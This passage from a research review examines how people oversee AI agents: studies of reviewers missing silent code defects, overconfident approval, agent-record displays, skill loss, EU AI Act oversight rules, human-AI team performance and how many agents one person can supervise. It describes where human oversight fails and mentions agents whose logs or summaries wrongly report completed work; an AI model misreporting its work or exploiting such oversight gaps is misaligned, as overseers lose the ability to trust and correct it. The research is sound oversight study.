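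An experiment could settle which effect is larger by randomly assigning people to share the work or delegate it, then measuring how many faults they find. A limited search found no such experiment with current agents. The closest are older studies of control tasks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) varied how much of a task people and a computer each controlled, to see whether intermediate levels would keep people involved. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation of a simulated attack with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation. That shows they were more alert during the task, but not that they would have found a fault in finished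 work.

The missing experiment would be tricky to design. People who share the work may fix some faults along the way, so the researchers would have to count those as well as the ones found at the end. They would also have to plant the same defects in everyone's finished work and give both groups the same total time. Otherwise the group that shared the work might do better only because it spent longer on it.

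### Where checking goes wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how people miss an agent's mistakes. Pattie Maes, who defended agents in the 1997 debate, co-wrote it. The researchers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, its code had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail. In the other two, its code had a silent defect but passed the tests.

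Participants had to use the agent and pass the tests before they could finish a task. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The researchers traced each person's actions, and the traces show where the other attempts went wrong.

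| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

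Very few participants skipped checking altogether, but in about two-thirds of the 43 failures, the participant had not checked anything specific to the task. They had, for instance, rerun an example from the instructions or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

One of the tasks was a billing program that adds up what a member owes from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A careful participant might enter an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15. The program correctly returns $40, so she concludes that it handles the different kinds of charge properly. If she enters a charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the program still returns $40, when it should return zero. Both tests take a few seconds and are relevant to the task, but only the one with a refund can reveal the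 defect.

Participants caught the billing defect in nine of 12 attempts, more often than any other. Only one person in 12 caught the hardest defect, which was in a program that combined overlapping classes in the same room. The program also merged two classes when one ended at the exact moment the next began. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant, and is weak evidence of how often people miss faults in general. The tasks were also short, and today's best agents would rarely make such elementary mistakes. The sequence of failures is more likely than the percentage to apply to other work.

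These results suggest that, before the agent starts, the person could write down a few examples with the right answers, such as "a $40 charge and a $40 refund leave $0". The examples would specify what the result must do and leave the method to the agent. They would come from her own understanding of the job, so a misunderstanding by the agent would not affect them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly advise people to record their own view before seeing the agent's. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would help only with requirements she thought of in advance.

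### Feeling careful and being careful

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was a very poor guide to whether the code worked.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

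People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the code after they found the defect. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks they resolved, about 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

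An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and the difference in time gives this idea some support. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. For example, a reviewer could leave the file open for ten minutes without reading it.

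Feedback may be more useful. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round, and they resolved 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice could explain part of the gain, since every participant received the feedback. Even if feedback caused most of the improvement, people rarely get it at work, because someone has to find a defect before a reviewer can be told about it.

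An obvious failure might also make people more careful for a while. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with failed tests, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved one of 11. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty. Vigilance may therefore fade after a single success, but the 11 attempts came from only six people. People who had already seen an obvious failure also did no better overall than those who had not (40% compared with 39%). Rapid fading is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger study, but it is not yet a basis for deciding how often to remind people to check.

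### A clearer record of the agent's work

If people don't know where to look for an agent's errors, the program could show them. Agents usually produce a record of their steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how to make that record easier to check.

The first study used Magentic-UI's original record, which participants found long and repetitive. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that showed the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained only two.

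In the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary and asked people to use them to judge finished answers. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. But it makes sense that the flowchart did worst, because it shows a sensible series of steps and hides what went wrong inside one of them.

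The third study compared the original record with a new display that combined the full record and the list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for small samples. The interval in brackets is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

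| | Original record | New display | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the new display, people who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but overall accuracy barely changed, and people who missed an error were more confident that they were right. All three estimates are uncertain because the study was small. The interval for the difference in time includes zero, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes it.

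On this evidence, the new display improved accuracy slightly but did not help people catch more errors. Participants made 48 judgements with each display and got two more right with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original record.

One possible reason is that the display relied on the agent's account. The researchers wrote the display's notes by hand but followed the record faithfully, so if the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside that requirement. A list of ticks is easier to read than a long log and may be more convincing, but it contains the same mistake. People need evidence from another source to catch it, such as the original website or an example they worked out themselves.

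Participants found the list of assumptions useful and wanted to know more about what the agent had looked for and failed to find. In the bakery's case, a note such as "assumed that orders close at six" would show the designer exactly what to check. The agent could write that note only if it had identified the closing time as an assumption.

### Losing the skill to check

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If using agents prevents people from becoming good programmers, it will also make them worse at finding an agent's mistakes.

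Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using an AI assistant affects what people learn. They gave 52 people who programmed regularly two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without any help.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group was not significantly faster, and some people in it spent several minutes composing their questions.

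The averages hide large differences between ways of using the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
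| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only slightly longer than those who delegated everything. People who kept asking the assistant to find and fix errors scored lowest. They exchanged many messages with it but relied on it to diagnose the problems. A mixed-initiative tool that encourages this kind of exchange could harm learning more than one that just writes the code for them.

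That comparison is only suggestive, because people chose their own style and each group was tiny. People who ask for explanations of code may already be more curious or better programmers. To find out whether the style itself matters, researchers would have to assign each person a style.

Other trials also found that AI can help or harm learning, and that the effect varies with how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Those who had been given an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's work at the time but lowered their later unaided performance by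 about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. A design that offers a hint or an explanation first therefore seems safer than one that starts with the answer, but these comparisons, too, depend on how people chose to use the AI.

Shen and Tamkin measured whether people learned something new in about an hour, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with experts who slowly lose what they already know. She noted that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running the plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Programming may be similar, since the experienced developers who review agents' code today learned by writing and repairing their own. A one-hour experiment can't show how well their successors will review code.

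Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Employers may find it hard to arrange similar practice for people who use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite a stricter warning.

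### What the EU expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

The requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the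 new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. An agent that builds a bakery's website would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

The experiments suggest that an overseer could have all of these abilities and still miss most of the faults that matter. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could inspect, test, edit and reject the agent's code, and the instructions told them not to treat passing tests as proof, but they still left 61% of the silent defects in place. Watching for anomalies doesn't help when faulty output looks normal, and being able to override a decision helps only if the overseer suspects it is wrong.

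Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard if people can't tell when it affects them. Participants usually felt confident even when they had missed a defect, and the people who accepted wrong answers from Microsoft's agent felt more confident when the display was better organised. A recruiter reviewing a ranked list of applicants could read every explanation, believe she was judging each case for herself, and not notice that the system had misread foreign qualifications. To catch the error, she would have to know it was a risk and check some of the original applications.

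The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to write the detailed standards. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. A standard could require an override button, a log and a training course, which are easy to inspect. It could also require companies to plant known faults in realistic cases and report how many their overseers find. A company using a recruitment system, for example, might add a few applications with misread qualifications each month. That would cost more, and the result would depend on the faults chosen, as it did with the billing and timetable programs. But it would measure whether overseers catch mistakes, which can't be judged from their confidence or the number of cases they have reviewed.

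## Shared control and full delegation compared on results

Someone deciding whether to work alongside an agent or hand it the whole job wants to know which gives the better result. Most studies of mixed-initiative tools don't show which, because they compare people using a new tool with people using an older one or none at all.

### Four scores for the same job

A full comparison needs four scores on the same task, with the same model wherever AI is used. Suppose the baker has 100 customer messages to sort into orders, complaints and everything else. The scores in this example are invented.

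| Who does the work | What happens | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The baker sorts every message herself | 60 |
| AI alone | The model sorts them from a standard description of the task | 80 |
| Shared control | They go through the messages together, and the baker has the last word | 72 |
| Delegation | The baker explains the task, the model sorts everything, and she looks over the finished list | 78 |

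An experiment that compared only the baker working alone and the baker sharing control with the model would correctly show that AI improved her score by 12 points, but not that she would have scored even higher by delegating the whole task to the model.

The team loses to the AI because the baker overrules it at the wrong times. She corrects 6 of its 20 mistakes but also changes 14 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, which gives 80 + 6 − 14 = 72. More generally, let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

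team's accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *c* − *A* × *s*

and the team beats the AI only when

*c* / *s* > *A* / (1 − *A*).

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the baker does better than the AI alone only if the share of its wrong answers she corrects is more than four times the share of its right answers she spoils. She corrects 30% and spoils 17.5%, a ratio of 1.7, so her changes make the results worse. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 19. A person who improves the results of a mediocre model can therefore worsen those of an excellent one, even if she is equally careful with both.

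### The record up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the largest early attempt to compare human-AI teams with both people alone and AI alone. They collected 106 experiments that had measured all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 effect sizes. For each experiment, they compared the team with whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI.

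On average, the teams did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen team result would beat a randomly chosen result from the better of those two about 44% of the time. The teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so the baker's invented scores follow the typical pattern in the real ones.

Comparing a human-AI team with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, is a strict test, because an employer has to choose between the two before seeing the scores. When they are about equally good, the higher score is also partly luck, which makes the team look slightly worse than it is.

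The results behind the average differed widely by type of task and by whether people or the AI did better alone. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did slightly better (0.19). That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Teams outperformed both people and the AI when people were the stronger of the two (0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

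Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. By the formula above, to beat the AI alone, both teams had to correct its mistakes at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. People apparently knew enough about birds to tell when to overrule the AI, but not enough about fake reviews, which they spotted barely more often than chance.

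These experiments are better evidence about how people take advice from AI than about mixed-initiative design. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, and their average effect (0.22) is far too uncertain to show a gain.

Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A re-analysis of the same data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that teams tended to do better in studies where people were told how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences could be responsible, but it makes sense that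 explanations help more once people have seen which ones to distrust.

### The same pattern with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier review but covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in that review. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of the work. By late October 2026 the agents had found 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the second gap to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant.

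Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a score for the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the model. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for tools such as Cocoa, where the user decides who does each step, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

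In a more recent small study, *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people tried to repair faulty queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. They had up to 20 minutes per query. With only a search engine, they produced a correct query in one of 16 attempts. With ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, they succeeded in 23 of 43. GPT-5.4 working alone on the same problems was right in 90 to 100% of runs.

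Participants ran out of time or gave up on 11 of the 43 attempts, and in more than half of the prompts that included a query, they left out what the query was supposed to do. Overruling good answers was not the main cause of failure. Some participants left out the query's purpose deliberately. In seven prompts they told the model not to give the answer away, and in one they asked for "just a small hint". Half of the participants were beginners, and a student who wants to understand the query has a good reason to ask for hints. Someone who only needs the query to work is better off pasting in the whole problem.

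### Where sharing the work came out ahead

The clearest result in favour of shared control over an autonomous agent comes from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024). Its shared workspace let a person and an agent both edit, search and send messages at any time. In the main study, 99 people used it to plan trips, write related-work sections for research papers, or analyse tables of data. Each person then compared the result with one an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request.

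| Task | How often people preferred the shared result |
|---|---|
| Travel plans | 86% |
| Data analysis | 74% |
| Reviews of earlier research | 66% |

Two features of the comparison favour shared control. First, people judged work they had helped to make, and earlier experiments found that taking part makes people feel the work is their own. Second, the autonomous agent had only the opening request, while the collaborative agent could learn the user's preferences during the work, such as wanting a quieter hotel. That is a real benefit of sharing the work, but an agent that asked three questions before starting might get much of the same benefit.

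Sharing control also had a drawback in tests with a simulated user and a limit of 30 steps. With GPT-4o, the model in the main study, the collaborative agent finished 73.5% of its travel plans and the autonomous one finished 87.3%. Finished plans scored an average of 0.667 out of 1 for the collaborative agent and 0.591 for the autonomous one. If unfinished plans count as zero, the averages are 0.49 and 0.52, so the collaborative agent loses its advantage. It also loses its advantage in data analysis, but stays ahead on reviews of earlier research. Real people finished every task, because they kept pushing the agent until it was done.

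Shao and colleagues also tested whether it helps when people and agents can work at the same time, a question that the study of CLEO, the design agent, had left open. They compared their system with a version that made the person and the agent take turns. Professional travel planners and data analysts preferred working simultaneously in 70% of comparisons. The travel planners were more satisfied with the simultaneous process but rated the finished plans nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.81 out of 1.

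### Coding assistants and coding agents

In an early comparison of programming tools, students did better with the more autonomous one. For *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions while the programmer works. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. They solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands.

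When students succeeded, they spent 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the agent's working time, the job took about 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved students effort but didn't finish sooner. Much of the saving came from chores such as installing software, which Copilot left to the student and which can be delegated without losing any meaningful authorship.

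The students inspected the agent's work, pointed out faults and asked for changes, so this result is not a clear win for delegation over shared control. The researchers had deliberately chosen problems that existing agents could not solve by themselves. If the agent would have failed alone, the 60% is partly due to the students, and the best arrangement was an agent that did nearly all the work with a person who told it what was still wrong.

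However, just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. On balance, the students preferred to keep using Copilot. None of them had used a coding agent before, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more practice and a newer model could change both the scores and the preference.

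### Advisers, coaches and delegates

The programming study changed both the tool and the way of working, whereas *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed only its role. In the experiment, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Players took turns proposing swaps of coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. A group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

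Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser proposed a move that the player could edit or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could choose to take any turn without the AI.

Groups in an earlier study without AI scored 53.7%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but not after correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The experiment therefore suggests an advantage for delegation but doesn't establish one.

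Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". They say that the AI proposed good trades in every role, but that people with an adviser or coach ignored them or changed them into smaller, safer ones. Their figures only partly support this. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. The accepted trades that came from the AI were also similar in number with the adviser and the delegate (158 and 160) and in value (3.20 and 3.29 per trade).

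Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without AI. These were worth 3.11 on average in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the adviser. The delegate's offers may have encouraged other players to be bolder, or good bargainers may have been more likely to propose trades themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, the model took more than ten seconds to respond, and players using the adviser or the coach, but not the delegate, then had to read the response and act on it.

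The human moves may not have lowered the scores. Simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents scored 59.5%, while groups with access to the delegate scored about 62%, although their members used it for only about half of their proposals. The gap is small enough to be chance.

The score also leaves out goodwill, which people may have been trying to build. Players often favoured even swaps, which seem fair but create less total value. Goodwill brings no benefit in an anonymous game that ends after nine turns, but a baker who buys flour from the same mill every week may sensibly accept a slightly worse price to stay on good terms with the miller.

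### Fewer clicks but no faster

For routine office work, whether people do a task themselves or ask an AI assistant to do it may hardly affect speed. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 small jobs in a website's administration system, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary screens. A hybrid group also had an AI assistant that could carry out the same operations, which they could use as they liked. An AI-first group had the same assistant but was told to rely on it as much as possible.

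Students with the assistant clicked, scrolled and changed pages less, but the three groups did not differ reliably in how long they took. Writing a request, waiting for the reply and checking the result apparently used up the time saved. The saving in effort is also less impressive than it sounds, because typed requests replace clicks almost by definition and the study did not count typing.

Members of the AI-first group could still use the ordinary screens whenever they wanted, so the study compares different mixtures of the same two methods and does not test full delegation. Its most useful finding may be that differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Students were no less willing to delegate a deletion than a search. Designers may therefore do better to let each person choose which tasks to hand over than to try to predict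 those choices.

### What people want to hand over

People's preferences don't reliably follow the results. After the bargaining games, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser next time, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many who chose the adviser said they liked staying in control. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players that the AI bargained better than people usually do, so some of this preference may have been reasonable caution about an unfamiliar AI.

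*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 things an agent might do for them. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health, emotional support and professional work. They wanted less automation when they expected to lose the fulfilment of doing something themselves. Many described, in their own words, an arrangement in which the agent does most of the work and they keep the final say.

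Travel is also where Shao and colleagues found the largest advantage for sharing the work. People may think of travel planning as a chore and forget how many preferences they have until they see a plan that doesn't match them. The survey described imaginary agents, so respondents never had to use what an agent produced.

People make finer distinctions between tasks when they use a real agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages. The students trusted the agent least with sending an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask before doing so (4.65). They did not react the same way when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake there could have had worse consequences. They could check the agent's answer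 about the assignment before acting on it, but they could not take back an email.

Pochampally and colleagues call the resulting dissatisfaction delegation regret. A student might agree that the email was good and still regret that the agent sent it without showing it to her. This helps reconcile the two studies, since people can like having an agent write their messages without wanting it to send them. A comparison based only on the quality of the email would therefore miss the students' main complaint. A preview before sending would address most of that complaint with little extra effort, as long as the agent doesn't also ask for approval of everything else.

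### What METR's trials can't settle

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trials of AI in real programming work. The trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they don't show whether sharing control gives better results than delegating fully. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18% for developers from the original study and by 4% for newly recruited ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect.

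Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the newer figures. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and the true saving is probably larger.

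Developers also chose how to use the AI. One of them, who described the first trial in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, could not remember whether they had been using agents when it began. Neither the 19% slowdown nor the later improvement is therefore evidence for or against delegation.

Timing was another problem in the newer trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the original task had taken them. This matters for any comparison of this kind, since much of the benefit of delegation is what the person gets done in the meantime, and a trial that times one task at a time won't measure that.

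METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of selected tasks by giving everyone the same task, which was to speed up a model-training script. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This measures the benefit of a better model, but the same design could compare styles of work if the researchers randomly assigned those instead.

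### Where a person adds information

The 2024 review's split between decisions and creation is a rough guide, but it probably matters more whether the person knows something that the model needs. A traveller knows that she hates early flights, and the baker knows that "the usual" from one customer means two rye loaves. Telling the model such things makes its work more accurate. People can do this without having to judge when to overrule the model, so they can help even a model that is much better at the task than they are.

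This advantage should largely survive better models, since greater skill does not reveal a preference the user hasn't stated. But a better agent may be able to learn those preferences by asking a few questions at the start, and delegation would then do nearly as well as sharing the work throughout. Shared control keeps an advantage when people discover what they want by seeing unfinished work, as designers often do. People's ideas can also add variety that a model working alone would not produce, as the experiments with story plans found.

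When the task description contains everything relevant and the answer is simply right or wrong, a person who is weaker at the task than the AI mostly introduces errors. Repairing a database query now seems to be such a task for most people. The same will become true of more tasks as models improve, so some of the older results in favour of human-AI teams probably no longer hold. People improved on a bird classifier that was right 73% of the time, but to improve on one that was right 95% of the time, they would have to overrule it far more selectively. In 2025, students helped a coding agent with problems that agents could not yet solve, and current agents would need less of that help.

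Losses for shared control can also be out of date. Many come from systems that showed people a recommendation and asked for a decision, which makes poor use of people who know things the AI doesn't. A stronger model with the same interface would probably increase the team's loss, but an interface that collected the person's knowledge first might eliminate it.

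## Where human attention runs out

A person can improve an agent's work by telling it things it doesn't know, but she may not have time to do that for ten agents at once. Robotics researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* used the term fan-out for the number of robots one user can operate effectively at the same time. Their reasoning applies equally well to AI agents.

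### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich pictured a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The operator gives it a direction and can then ignore it until it meets an obstacle. Let *N* be the time it makes good progress unattended, and *I* the attention it then needs before it can continue. Each cycle lasts *N* + *I* and occupies the operator for *I*, so the robot takes up a fraction *I* / (*N* + *I*) of her time. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

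fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

As a rough illustration, suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before someone has to check the result. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed a silent defect and 10.8 when they fixed it. Those times cover the whole task, so they are only a stand-in for checking time. At 5.8 minutes of attention per run, one person can supervise about 4.4 agents, and at 10.8 minutes about 2.9. Fan-out does not measure the quality of supervision, since someone who approves every result after ten seconds has a fan-out of 121.

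The obvious way to supervise more agents is to let each one run for longer. But an agent that works longer usually produces more to check. If review always takes a fixed fraction *r* of the running time, then *I* = *rN* and

fan-out = (*N* + *rN*) / *rN* = 1 + 1/*r*

The running time cancels out, so if *r* is a quarter, fan-out is five whether the agents run for 20 minutes or 20 hours. Only the length of each review changes, from five minutes to five hours.

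Longer runs therefore raise fan-out only if review time grows proportionally less than run time. Suppose a 20-minute run needs 5 minutes of review. If a 40-minute run needs 7.5 minutes, fan-out rises from 5 to 6.3. If the longer run needs 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to work out how more parts fit together, fan-out falls to 4.3.

Faster agents don't solve the problem either. If an agent finishes the same job in 10 minutes instead of 20, and checking still takes 5.8 minutes, fan-out drops to 2.7. The person still gets through only about ten jobs an hour, because checking fills all her time. She can check more work only by spending less time on each job.

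Olsen and Goodrich also warned that *N* and *I* affect each other. They imagined a robot that could reason by itself for a long time, but only if the operator wrote its instructions in formal logic. Writing them might take more effort than the robot's independence saved. Similarly, a baker may be no better off with an agent that can work all afternoon if she has to write a four-page specification first.

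### Queues and lost threads

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two may finish together, and one has to wait. The table below shows what happens if run and review times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5.8 minutes. It uses the standard queueing model of one mechanic who looks after several machines.

| Agents | Running, on average | Waiting for attention | Jobs checked per hour |
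|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 10.2 |

Going from two agents to four adds more than three jobs an hour, while going from six to eight adds less than one. With eight agents, more of them are waiting than working, and the person is busy 98% of the time. That leaves her little slack when something goes badly wrong.

Switching between agents takes time too. If she needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each 5.8-minute review becomes 7.8 minutes and fan-out falls from 4.4 to 3.6. Olsen and Goodrich expected switching time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to keep the state of each one in mind.

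Fan-out also depends on how much operators trust their robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual models overestimate fan-out. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. Operators interrupt their robots too early if they underestimate this time and leave them idle if they overestimate it.

### What supervising agents is like in practice

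For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. The most each person had run at once was typically between three and eight, though one sent small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood showed how to reverse the fan-out equation and use the number of robots a person keeps active to calculate how much attention each one takes. If the Microsoft developers were fully occupied with three agents, each agent needed about one minute of attention for every two minutes it ran.

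Many users occasionally found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. One user went back to an earlier window and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do.

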